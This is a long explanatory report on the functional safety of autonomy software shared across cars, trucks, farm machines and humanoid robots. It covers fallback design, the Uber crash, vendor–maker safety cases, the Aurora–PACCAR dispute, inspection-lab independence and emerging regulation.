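Machines can also fail together because they depend on the same outside signal. From May 10 to 12, 2024, the strongest geomagnetic storm in more than two decades disturbed satellite positioning and caused farm losses in the United States, according to *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025). A Nebraska farmer told 404 Media that tractors were stopped at the ends of fields in the middle of corn planting (*Solar Storm Knocks Out Tractor GPS Systems During Peak Planting Season*).

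A John Deere dealer told customers that the storm had affected every brand of GPS, Business Insider reported, so buying a different brand would not have avoided the problem. The dealer first advised farmers to turn off RTK, the most precise positioning method, and use other correction services, which also depended on satellites. The next morning it said it believed those services had lost accuracy too, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Geomagnetic Storms Affect GPS Signals, Deere Dealer Warns Customers*.

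John Deere's *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm* reports that the storm affected two older receiver models most. The newest model normally tracks about 40 satellites from several groups and can discard signals that a storm has disturbed. Deere sells these receivers and gives no measurements from the storm, but the explanation is plausible. Using several sources helps as long as the same event doesn't disturb them all.

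Some of the damage outlasted the storm because farm machines store the position of each row at planting and follow it later when they spray or harvest. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the dealer's warning that for months afterwards, the stored lines wouldn't match where crops planted during the storm actually were. A vendor that collected those recordings for training would also have to find and remove the wrong positions.

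The 2024 storm was unusually strong, but positioning failed again in November 2025, when another storm caused errors of more than 10 metres in parts of the United States, according to Space Daily's *The November 2025 geomagnetic superstorm pushed satellite-positioning errors beyond 10 metres* (2026). That is at least 500 times the margin of one or two centimetres that path-following farm machines rely on. Researchers estimated that the same storm during spring planting could have cost farmers hundreds of millions of dollars.

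A tractor that stops when it loses its signal wastes the farmer's time, but *Powerful solar storms are a nightmare for farmers* reports that some machines veered off course in May 2024. A driverless tractor therefore needs to detect when its position is wrong, for example by checking it against camera images and the distance its wheels have rolled.

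## Stopping safely when the software fails

A machine that detects a fault, such as a wrong position or a crashed driving model, must also respond to it. In a common design, a complex trained model proposes what the machine should do, and a much simpler system checks each proposal and can take over. Engineers can verify the simpler system by conventional methods.

NVIDIA sells this arrangement for cars. Its product brief shows an end-to-end driving model alongside a conventional stack of separate perception, prediction and planning software. Safety checks test for anomalies and uncertainty, and the car then follows either the model's verified plan or a fallback plan. NVIDIA says the checks in the car include rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking.

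### From the fault to a standstill

Suppose the main computer of a driverless truck fails at 80 km/h. The backup has to complete four steps:

1. **Detect the fault.** The main computer sends a signal every 50 ms to show that it is running, and the checker treats three missing signals in a row as a failure. This catches a crash but not a confident mistake. To catch those, the checker has to compare the planned path with its own measurements, for instance by testing whether the path leaves the road or runs into something the radar has detected.
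2. **Choose a response.** The truck could slow down, pull over, stop in its lane or brake as hard as possible. The choice depends on the traffic and on which parts still work.
3. **Act in time.** A backup computer sends commands to the brakes and steering.
4. **Reach the safe state and stay there.** The brakes must hold without power, and the truck mustn't set off again until someone has found the fault.

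The time available can be very short. Suppose the failure leaves the truck accelerating sideways at a = 1 m/s², half a metre from the next lane. By the time the backup starts to steer, t seconds later, the truck has drifted ½at². If the backup steers back equally hard, it needs another t seconds to cancel the sideways speed, and the truck drifts the same distance again. The total is

d = at²

If the truck can drift d = 0.5 m before leaving its lane, the time available, t, is 0.7 seconds. Waiting for three missing signals takes 0.15 seconds. If choosing a response takes another 0.05 seconds and the steering needs 0.3 seconds to react, the truck drifts 0.25 m and stays in its lane. If engineers require ten missing signals to avoid false alarms, the truck drifts about 0.7 m and enters the next lane.

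A checker also helps less if it shares the main system's blind spots. Suppose the main system plans something dangerous once in 10,000 hours and the checker misses 1% of such plans. If the two fail independently, a dangerous plan gets through once in a million hours. But if both rely on the same camera, and 10% of the dangerous plans come from something that camera can't see, the checker misses all of those too, and a dangerous plan gets through about once in 92,000 hours.

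The vendor can reuse the signals between computers, the fault records and much of the switching logic on every machine. The time limits, stopping distances and possible responses depend on the machine, and sometimes the check does too. "Don't drive into anything solid" is a good rule for a car, but it would stop a combine at the edge of the crop. The combine's checker may need its own trained model to tell a person from standing wheat, in which case the checker would no longer be simple.

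### Where each machine can stop

| Machine | Safe state | Danger created by stopping | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Parked at the side of the road | Another car hits it from behind if it stops in its lane | Backup steering, brakes, power and computer, and enough working sensors to pull over |
| Loaded truck on a motorway | On a wide shoulder or off the motorway | It blocks a lane of fast traffic, or jackknifes if the wheels lock | The same, plus reserve air pressure and brake control for the trailer |
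| Combine | Standing still with the header stopped | A grain cart driving alongside hits it, or someone approaches a header that is still turning | Separate shut-offs for the wheels and header, and a lock against restarting |
| Haul truck on a slope | Standing still with the brakes locked | It rolls away, or blocks the ramp for the trucks behind | Brakes that springs apply when pressure fails, and reserve power for steering |
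| Humanoid | Sitting or kneeling, then switched off | It falls on someone or drops its load | Power and motor control until it is down |

A car or truck often has to keep driving after a failure because cutting the power, though easier to engineer, could leave it in a traffic lane. Braking gently at 1.5 m/s², a truck needs about 15 seconds and 165 m to stop from 80 km/h. If the next wide shoulder is 2 km away and the truck slows to 60 km/h, it has to keep sensing the road, steering and braking for another two minutes.

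A truck needs more distance to stop on a downhill slope because gravity works against the brakes. Suppose a haul truck can brake at 2 m/s² on level ground. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity accelerates it forward by about 1 m/s², leaving only half the deceleration. From 40 km/h, it needs about 60 m to stop instead of 31 m. A fallback plan based on the level-ground figure would stop the truck too late. Once the truck has stopped, the brakes have to hold it for hours without engine power.

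Cutting the power to a humanoid is itself dangerous because the robot can collapse. If a 65 kg robot's centre of mass drops 0.8 m, the fall releases about as much energy as a 25 kg sack dropped from 2 m. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of the company's humanoid, Digit, had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new danger because Digit fell if it had trouble communicating with the controller.

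Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a "category 1" stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that the motors keep their power while the robot slows down and lose it afterwards. This stop works if the driving software fails, but not if the battery or a leg motor fails. People would still need to stay at least the robot's height away, unless it can also fall safely.

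### What the truck maker has to build in

A vendor can write the fallback software, but the machine maker has to design a second steering system into the vehicle. Daimler Truck has done so in a version of its Freightliner Cascadia for its subsidiary Torc, as Torc's *Scaling Physical AI for Autonomous Trucking Today* describes.

Daimler says the truck meets more than 1,500 engineering requirements and has a backup set of electronically controlled systems, including a power network. Daimler also installs the sensors and main computing parts on the production line, so Torc doesn't have to retrofit them. In October 2024 the truck drove itself on a closed track at up to 65 mph (105 km/h), and Torc plans a commercial launch in 2027. Torc reports no tests in which engineers deliberately disabled the steering or power at speed. Such tests would be the most useful evidence of whether the backups work.

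Two steering motors on the same power cable both stop if the cable breaks, which is a common-cause failure. A backup can also fail unnoticed before the truck needs it. Suppose the main and backup steering each fail once in 10,000 hours. If engineers test the backup only every 1,000 hours, a failure goes unnoticed for 500 hours on average, and there is a 5% chance that the backup is already broken when the main steering fails. The truck then loses all steering about once in 200,000 hours. If the truck tests the backup before every ten-hour trip, this falls to about once in 20 million hours.

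Torc belongs to the company that builds its trucks, so both had a reason to pay for this work. An independent vendor has to persuade each machine maker to do it, and a maker that expects to sell only a few hundred driverless combines has much less reason to redesign them.

### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

NVIDIA wants to supply some of the common parts. In June 2026, it announced Halos for Robotics, which extends its safety system for cars to humanoids, forklifts and other industrial robots (NVIDIA, 2026). Halos for Robotics includes a computer, an operating layer called Halos Core, and software that uses external cameras.

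According to NVIDIA, the IGX Thor computer has a small safety processor with its own power, clock and connections. If the main processor freezes while running a large AI model, the safety processor should still be able to stop the robot. The two processors share a chip, though, so damage to it could disable both. The design also reports hardware errors to a separate safety microcontroller. In one version of Halos Core, AI programs run under Linux and safety functions run under QNX, a real-time operating system, with a software barrier between them.

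The external cameras are for places where a robot's own sensors work poorly. NVIDIA's example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Its sensors can mistake the cargo or trailer walls for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. The camera system works as follows:

1. Software detects people and forklifts in the camera images and turns their movements into events, such as "a worker has entered the loading area".
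2. A monitor checks whether the images are still reliable. It raises an alarm if something blocks a camera, the connection drops or the light changes too much.
3. Another program combines the events from several cameras and discards any that arrive too late.
4. A simple set of rules on the safety processor decides what the forklift may do. If the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty, the rules temporarily switch off its onboard safety functions, so that it can work at full speed. If a worker enters or the images become unreliable, the rules switch them back on.

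Unlike an ordinary fallback, the camera system can remove a safeguard as well as add one. The final rules are simple, but they depend on a trained model that detects people. If that model misses a worker and the monitor detects no fault, the rules will allow the forklift to go faster, because they are being applied correctly to false information. Delay also matters, since a forklift moving at 2 m/s travels a metre in the half second that the cameras and software might need to react.

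Halos for Robotics shares its development processes, its tools and Halos Core with Halos for cars. NVIDIA argues that this foundation is proven and can be extended to robots without being rebuilt. That is plausible for detecting a memory error or a frozen program. The shared foundation is less useful for deciding how the machine should respond, because automatic emergency braking doesn't help a humanoid keep its balance. Both the car and robot versions leave the steering motors, brakes and legs to the machine maker.

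Certification is also further along for cars than for robots. According to NVIDIA, the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified DriveOS 6.0, from the line of car software that Halos Core continues, to the strictest automotive safety level. For robots, NVIDIA's June announcement says another testing company, TÜV Rheinland, "is inspecting" the computer, Halos OS and the sensor connection to see whether they are ready for certification. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* calls the computer "certified hardware", but elsewhere tells customers to check the documents for their own configuration, which a buyer should do before relying on the word "certified".

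TÜV Rheinland has inspected the forklift example as a safety concept, a stage that comes before approving a forklift for work. The camera software is in early access. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.2 say that some features shouldn't be used in production, and list the monitor for unreliable images as a preview. Without that monitor, images from a blocked camera might cause the rules to keep the forklift's safety functions switched off.

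Agility is the first company to adopt parts of Halos for Robotics. It is building the computer and Halos Core into its own system for detecting people near Digit, and plans to have NVIDIA's inspection lab examine that system before seeking outside certification. OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* reports that Agility's chief executive had earlier described a first laboratory prototype of a robot for work close to people, with full commercial availability targeted for early 2027. Digit already works in factories and warehouses, but that record provides little evidence about the new system.

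Keeping Digit away from people is only a partial solution. An Agility executive quoted by Tech Briefs pointed out that a humanoid is useful mainly because it can touch things, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that it must never touch anything.

### Two firms' safety functions on one car

A vendor's fallback can also conflict with a safety function that the machine already has. On March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 driven by Uber's experimental software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but it was off. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timeline:

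| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Uber's radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The software switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It discards her earlier positions at each change, so it doesn't predict that she will cross |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises an emergency and begins a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
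| 0.2 s | The pause ends. The software sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gently |
| 0.02 s | The safety driver starts to steer |
| 0 s | The car hits the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software also limited braking to 7 m/s² and the build-up of braking to 5 m/s³. If it couldn't avoid a collision within those limits, it wouldn't brake hard to make the impact less severe.

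A rough calculation suggests that removing the pause alone would not have helped much. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 m from the point of impact. If it had braked immediately, with deceleration limited to building up at 5 m/s³, it would have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash Uber raised this limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 24 mph. Most of the available time had already passed because the software failed to predict her path.

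The safety driver was supposed to be the fallback, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. But the software gave no warning when the pause began, and Uber had stopped putting a second person in the car about five months earlier.

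Volvo's automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the braking switched on. The car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The system was also designed to respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed at the time. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

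Uber had real reasons to disable Volvo's system. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so each system could have misread the other's signals. The brake controller also had no rule for which braking command to follow if both systems sent one. Unexpected braking can also cause accidents. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed sudden braking.

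The argument against disabling Volvo's system is that an independent system is most useful when the main one is wrong. Volvo's system didn't depend on Uber's classification of the woman, so it might have braked while Uber's software was still treating her as a new object. The NTSB also criticized Uber for switching off Volvo's functions "without replacing their full capabilities". The forklift system switches the onboard safety functions back on when a person appears, but Uber's design left Volvo's off whenever the software was driving.

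By the time Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had resolved the technical conflict by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on a priority rule for the brakes, so Volvo's system could stay on. The conflict therefore justified delaying public tests or running them at much lower speeds, but not driving at 45 mph with one person as the only backup.

A vendor of a shared stack may face the same conflict on every machine that already has its own collision avoidance. The vendor can't simply copy the priority rule from one machine to the next. Following whichever system brakes harder may be reasonable for a car on a dry road, but it could make a loaded haul truck slide on a wet slope.

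## Dividing the safety case between vendor and machine maker

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. With a shared autonomy stack, two firms each hold part of the evidence. The vendor knows how it tested the driving model, and the machine maker knows how quickly the brakes respond. If the firms don't combine their parts of the argument, each may assume that the other has dealt with a danger.

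### Arguing that a part is safe before its machine exists

A vendor often develops software before it knows every machine that will run it. ISO 26262 calls such a product a "safety element out of context". The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electronics industry association, says it can be a hardware part, a piece of software or a whole system, as long as its developers intend it for several safety-related systems and don't know which one it will end up in. Typical examples are microcontrollers and AUTOSAR components, which are much smaller than a driving stack.

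Guo (2021), in *Renesas Functional Safety Support for Automotive (3)*, describes the process from the viewpoint of a chip maker. Together with ZVEI's advice to customers, it comes to four steps:

1. The vendor writes down what it assumes. This includes the safety requirements that the final machine will probably have, and the conditions that the machine maker must make true, called assumptions of use.
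2. The vendor develops and tests the software on that basis and builds a safety case for it. A safety manual tells the machine maker about the assumptions and explains how to install and test the software.
3. The machine maker works out the requirements of its own machine, compares them with the assumed ones and checks every assumption of use.
4. If an assumption doesn't hold, the firms analyse the consequences. They can change the software, change the machine or add another safeguard. If none of these works, the software is unsuitable for that machine.

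The vendor's safety case therefore no longer applies if the machine maker breaks one of its assumptions, even if the software runs exactly as before. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) states that a vendor can develop a component to an assumed automotive safety level, but that level becomes valid only after the machine maker has integrated the component.

Intertek, which sells certification and advice on this subject, says most integration problems come from violated assumptions rather than technical failures, but it gives no figures. Guo, writing for a supplier, acknowledges that checking all the assumptions can take customers a long time and require a good knowledge of the software.

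The two firms divide the work in a development interface agreement. The consultancy LHP defines this as a documented agreement, approved by both sides, on how they share responsibilities, information and deliverables. It might commit the machine maker to measuring brake delay on three machines by a set date, sending the vendor the raw data, and reporting any later change to the brake controller. LHP warns that neither a safety clause added to a purchase order nor standard text copied from another project counts as such an agreement.

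Part 8 of ISO 26262 contains the rules for dividing development between firms. The published edition dates from 2018. On October 14, 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of the next edition (ISO, 2026). The draft exempts systems already in development when the new edition appears.

### The same software on a car and a combine

Suppose a vendor sells software that stops a car when a person is in the way. Its safety manual lists three assumptions: the brakes begin to act within 0.3 seconds, the cameras are clean, and people stand upright. A combine maker wants to use the same software, but the combine's brakes take 0.8 seconds to begin to act, harvesting raises dust, and a worker may be crouching in the crop. These figures are invented.

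| Claim in the vendor's safety case | Does it hold on the combine? | New evidence | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software sends a stop command within 0.1 s of recognising a person | Yes, if the computer and the other programs on it are the same | A check of the configuration and a short timing test | Machine maker, using the vendor's test |
| The machine stops within the calculated distance | No | Brake measurements with a full and an empty grain tank, and new calculations | Machine maker measures, vendor recalculates |
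| The cameras give a clear view | Not in dust | Field tests, and proof that the software notices when it can't see | Machine maker runs the field tests, vendor tests the software |
| The model recognises people | Only upright people in the open | Training and tests with people who are crouching or partly hidden | Vendor, with recordings and fields from the machine maker |
| No claim, because a car has no header | Not applicable | Proof that the header stops turning in time | Machine maker |

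The brakes are the easiest problem because the machine maker can measure them. Suppose the combine travels at 8 km/h and can slow down at 2 m/s². By the earlier formula for stopping distance, it needs 1.9 m with the vendor's assumed delay and 3.0 m with the real one. If the worker is 2.5 m ahead of the header when the software sends the stop command, the header would stop 0.6 m short of the worker with the assumed delay, but with the real delay it would hit the worker at about 5 km/h. At 6 km/h the combine would need only 2.0 m, so the maker could keep its slow brakes and limit the speed instead.

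The vendor could have made this claim easier to reuse. Guo describes two ways to verify software with adjustable settings. The supplier can test each customer's configuration, or it can test a range in advance and show that the customer's configuration lies within it. If the vendor had verified the software for any brake delay between 0.1 and 1 second, the combine maker would only have had to enter the right number. But adjustable settings, like operating conditions, have too many combinations to test, so suppliers such as Renesas use methods that choose a smaller set of tests.

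Software can also do part of the checking. *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles* (Nenchev, 2025) defines safe behaviour mathematically and models each vehicle's sensors, actuators and computer. An automatic analysis then determines whether the same adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, can behave safely on every vehicle. The analysis took minutes per vehicle configuration, for both a conventional controller and a neural network. A similar check could have caught the combine's slow brakes, but it would be much harder to apply to the crouching worker, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a half-hidden person looks like in wheat.

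The assumption about cameras has a different flaw, which is its wording. If the combine maker fitted air nozzles that kept the lenses clean, the assumption would be true, but dust in the air could still hide the worker. A better assumption would be that the camera can distinguish a person-sized target at 15 m, which the machine maker can test in a field during harvest.

The combine maker can't ensure that people in the field will be standing upright. It could require the operator to keep everyone out, but the safety case would then depend on a fence or a rule that people may ignore. Otherwise the vendor has to train the model on crouching people and test it again. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 1% of them, the model would have to detect a crouching person in about 300 consecutive tests under realistic conditions. Only the vendor can retrain the model, but the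 combine maker is more likely to have the machines and fields for testing, so their agreement has to state who pays for the tests and who decides when they are sufficient.

The combine may also receive functions it doesn't need, such as changing lanes. ZVEI notes that ISO 26262 accepts unneeded functions if engineers can ensure these stay off, for example by monitoring which parts of the program run. Deleting them would create a special version for one customer, and the vendor would lose the benefit of qualifying one product for everybody. Disabling or deleting a function works better in conventional code than in an end-to-end model, where changing lanes and avoiding a person may use the same weights.

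### Standards for different machines

ISO 26262 wouldn't apply to the combine, because ISO (2018) limits it to series-production road vehicles. Even for a car, it wouldn't be enough to deal with the crouching worker, because it covers dangers from malfunctions, and a model that never learned to recognise crouching people hasn't malfunctioned. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers dangers that arise even when every part works as designed.

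The table below relies mainly on two documents from ANAB, a US accreditation body. Its *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) for NVIDIA's inspection lab lists the editions of the standards the lab was using in June 2025. An ANAB announcement (2025) links some of these standards to types of machine.

| Machines | Standard and edition | Subject | Whom it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262:2018, with a draft of Part 8 in ballot since October 2026 | Malfunctions of electronics and software | Vehicle makers and their suppliers |
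| Road vehicles | ISO 21448:2022 | Dangers without a malfunction | Vehicle makers and their suppliers |
| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | AI in safety-related functions | Developers of the AI and of the vehicle |
| Earth-moving and mining machines | ISO's 2021 specification for collision-avoidance devices | Messages that slow or stop the machine | Makers of the machine and of the device |
| Farm machines | ISO 25119, with parts from 2018 and 2019 and amendments from 2020 | Safety-related parts of control systems | Designers of the control system |
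| Partly or fully autonomous farm machines | ISO 18497, Parts 1 to 4, 2024 | Safety of the autonomous machine | Designers of the machine |
| Factory automation, mobile robots and driverless forklifts | IEC 61508:2010 and ISO 13849-1:2023 | Safety-related electronics and control systems | Designers of the control system, including suppliers |
| Humanoids | IEC 61508:2010 | Safety-related electronics in general | Designers of the electronics |

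For humanoids, ANAB's announcement lists only the general standard IEC 61508. The standard gives engineers a method for developing a reliable stop function, but they have to work out for themselves what a safe stop is for a robot on two legs.

A vendor can reuse its evidence from one row of the table in another, but it can't simply transfer a certificate. Intertek calls the automotive component "a starting point" and says that other standards have similar ideas about reusable components but don't formally recognise ISO 26262's "safety element out of context". The firms have to recheck the assumptions, may have to recalculate reliability figures by another standard's rules, and must rewrite the safety case.

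### Aurora and PACCAR

A truck maker and a vendor working on the same vehicle can disagree about its safety case. In spring 2025 Aurora Innovation, which develops a driving system for trucks, began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in Peterbilts with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks PACCAR, which makes Peterbilts, asked for a person to sit there.

Aurora's chief executive announced the change on May 16. Urmson (2025), in *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, gave PACCAR's reason as "certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". In ISO 26262, a "base vehicle" is a truck or bus before another firm adds its equipment, and it can include the engine, steering and brakes. Urmson didn't identify the parts, as Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) pointed out. So people outside the two companies can't judge how much the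 parts mattered for safety.

Aurora maintained that the truck didn't need the person. Urmson wrote that the company's safety case covered nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, and that its system had driven more than 6,000 miles without a driver. He said Aurora had agreed out of respect for a long-time partner.

The mileage is weak evidence, because even 6,000 miles without a dangerous failure would support only a rate below one in 2,000 miles. The tests are more relevant, but their number doesn't show how many of them concerned the prototype parts. PACCAR could presumably judge better how those parts might fail. If Aurora assumed in its safety case that they were as reliable as production parts, and PACCAR wasn't ready to confirm this, PACCAR had good reason to object.

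It is less clear whether the remedy made the truck safer. Aurora moved an observer, who had been riding in the back on some trips, to the driver's seat. An Aurora spokesperson told the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking that observers "do not operate or intervene" while the truck drives itself, but help it get moving again after it has pulled over. An observer following those instructions could do little about a failing part at highway speed.

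Aurora then bought tractors from another manufacturer, International, and hired the engineering firm Roush Industries to fit them with its system. Heavy Duty Trucking reported ahead of the launch that Aurora would complete a safety case for these trucks before running them without a "partner-requested observer". The safety work on the Peterbilts evidently wasn't sufficient for the new trucks, even though both were highway tractors with driving systems from the same vendor.

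*Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (Transport Topics, 2026) reports that the International trucks went into service on July 22, 2026, without needing a person in the cab. Aurora wants 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Aurora's system had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June.

PACCAR still has "no plans to take the driver out at this point in time," its chief executive, Preston Feight, said on July 28, as quoted in Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026). According to the article, the exception is Peterbilt trucks with software from another vendor, Kodiak, which run without people on private roads in the oil fields of Texas and New Mexico. PACCAR still works with Aurora and is testing a truck designed for self-driving. Volvo's autonomous truck division, which also works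 with Aurora, plans driverless operation of factory-built trucks in the first quarter of 2027, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026).

Aurora could switch to another truck because it owned the fleet and could pay for the conversion. A vendor that only licenses its software to machine makers can't overrule them this way.

### When the vendor also supplies the tests

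A machine maker that can't check a vendor's work may rely on the vendor's own test results. But the same vendor may sell the driving software, the simulator that tests it and the tool that grades the tests, as Applied Intuition does.

Buying the driving software, simulator and grading tool from one vendor is convenient, and the vendor's engineers know best where their software is weak. But one mistaken belief can enter all three products. Suppose the engineers believe the combine's brakes respond in 0.3 seconds, when they take longer. The driving software then brakes too late, the simulated combine stops too soon, and the grading tool records a pass. Every tool works as designed, and more simulated tests wouldn't reveal the error. A machine maker can catch it cheaply by measuring the brakes itself and repeating some of the simulated stops on a real combine.

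An assessor's independence is a matter of degree. ISO 26262 defines an assessment as an examination of whether a product achieves the standard's objectives, and assigns each assessment a level of independence. An assessor can work for the same company as the developers. Guo writes that Renesas has a quality assurance team at level I3, the strictest, and a separate internal team for technical assessments, and also works with outside assessors. An internal team can refuse to approve a product if its managers don't answer to the people who want to ship it, but its employer still earns money from the sale.

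### NVIDIA's inspection lab

NVIDIA runs a lab that inspects whether other companies have correctly integrated its Halos safety products into their cars and robots. According to NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, inspectors first share their checklists with the customer. They then carry out a series of audits, each ending with a list of open points, and finally issue a report. NVIDIA calls a product "Halos Certified" if it passes.

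ANAB has accredited NVIDIA's Halos inspection lab under ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. The accreditation covers the lab, not the machines it inspects. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) describes it as independent verification that the lab meets requirements for competence, consistency and impartiality.

The accredited work is narrow. In every field the certificate lists, inspectors check conformity "by review of documentation". They mostly compare the customer's documents with NVIDIA's own safety manuals and requirements, which are based on standards such as ISO 26262. For AI safety and UN vehicle regulations, they check against the standards and regulations directly.

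If the combine maker used such a lab, an inspector could notice that the maker's brake report gives 0.8 seconds where NVIDIA's manual requires 0.3. This check would be valuable because violated assumptions are so common. But if the report wrongly gave 0.3 seconds, an inspector who reviewed only documents would probably accept it. The inspector would also be unlikely to notice an important assumption missing from the manual, because the manual is what they check the report against.

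ANAB's certificate classifies the lab as "Type C (second party)". PJLA's *LF 56 Inspection*, a checklist from another accreditation body, defines a Type C body as part of an organisation involved in designing, making, supplying, installing, using or maintaining the items it inspects. In ANAB's 2025 announcement, an NVIDIA vice president called the lab's work "rigorous, independent evaluation". The lab is independent of the robot's maker but not of NVIDIA, which sold the maker the robot's computer and safety software.

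A new edition of the standard for inspection bodies was published on March 27, 2026, and accredited bodies have three years to adopt it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. ANSI's *2026 Revision of ISO/IEC 17020* describes the changes to the old system of Types A, B and C as significant. NVIDIA's certificate, issued under the 2012 edition, expires on January 2, 2027.

*ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from Australia's accreditation body NATA, describes the new categories of inspection body. A Type A body can't belong to a company that designs or supplies the inspected items or similar competing ones. Every other body is "non-A". A non-A body must separate responsibility for inspection from its other activities, and the same person normally may not both design and inspect an item. NVIDIA's lab seems to be non-A as long as it inspects systems that contain NVIDIA products.

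### What outside certifiers add

NVIDIA says that final certification by an outside agency "remains a separate assessment". *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026) lists six companies whose certification the lab helps its customers prepare for: TÜV Rheinland, UL Solutions, TÜV SÜD, exida, SGS and CertX.

An outside certifier can examine the whole robot, including its motors, brakes and mechanical parts, and has no chip to sell. Some certifiers are also accredited for testing. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2026) for exida, for example, covers testing under ISO/IEC 17025. A certifier that tests the product may find faults that don't appear in the documents. Before relying on a certificate, a machine maker should read its scope to see whether it involved physical tests.

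Outside certifiers also face commercial pressure, because the company that wants the certificate usually pays them. They may also rely on the in-house lab. According to GGBA, a Swiss agency that promotes business locations, CertX and SGS recognise NVIDIA's lab. The lab's programme includes more than 40 companies, some of them certification bodies. If a certifier accepts the lab's report without checking it, two certificates may be based on the same inspection.

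The best argument for in-house assessment is that NVIDIA's inspectors can ask the engineers who designed the chip and see many customers integrate it, so they may recognise a common mistake quickly. They can also find it while the robot maker can still change the design cheaply. ISO/IEC 17020 provides some protection against bias, because it requires an inspection body to look for threats to its impartiality and forbids it from paying inspectors in a way that influences their results.

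The argument against relying on NVIDIA's in-house lab is that NVIDIA benefits when its customers' products reach the market, and that its inspectors may share its designers' blind spots. Separate managers and careful pay rules reduce the conflict of interest but do little about the shared blind spots. The lab is therefore well suited to checking whether a customer has followed the manual, but a machine maker needs an assessor who is free to conclude that the manual is wrong when judging whether the whole machine is safe enough.

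### Who may see the code, the data and the results

An assessor can only question what it is allowed to see. Guo lists the source code, the safety manual and the assessment report among the materials that a software supplier makes available for integration. But Guo is describing relatively small products, such as operating systems and chip drivers. A vendor of a driving stack may be more reluctant to reveal code it regards as its main advantage. TRATON's "white-box" operating layer shows that a large buyer can get more access.

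An engineer at the combine maker could find the assumed brake delay in the source code. The code would be little help in predicting how the model responds to a crouching worker, because that depends on the model's weights and training data. To assess that response, the combine maker needs the number of crouching people in the training data and separate test results for each posture, crop and level of dust, because an average could hide poor results for crouching people.

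The vendor may have a good reason not to show the training data itself. It can train a shared stack on recordings from several customers' machines, so showing the data to one combine maker could expose a competitor's recordings. An outside assessor could examine the data under a confidentiality agreement and give the combine maker only the counts and error rates. The combine maker would then know whether the training covered its own conditions without seeing other customers' recordings.

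Confidentiality can also keep a warning from reaching the people who need it. Under ISO/IEC 17020, an inspection body must keep what it learns confidential unless the client publishes it or agrees to its release, or the law or a contract provides for disclosure. NATA lists these rules among the parts of the standard that haven't changed in substance. Suppose an inspector working for the combine maker finds a fault in the vendor's software that also affects highway trucks. The inspector couldn't warn the truck makers unless one of those exceptions applied. Each machine maker's contract with the vendor should therefore require the vendor to report any safety fault found on another customer's machine.

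## Who answers in law: approval, recall and liability

A vendor and a machine maker can divide their safety work by contract, but they can't decide that way which of them answers to a regulator or an injured person. The law imposes three separate duties: showing that a machine is safe enough to sell or use, reporting and repairing defects that appear later, and compensating the people the machine injures. With a shared autonomy stack, each duty can fall on a different firm.

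The rules also depend on the machine. In the EU, the same person-detection software falls under one law in a truck, another in a tractor and a third in a combine. Between December 9, 2026 and the end of January 2027, new EU rules take effect on product liability, machinery and, unless enough countries object, automated driving.

### Approval of driverless road vehicles

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The rules set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They are due to start in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

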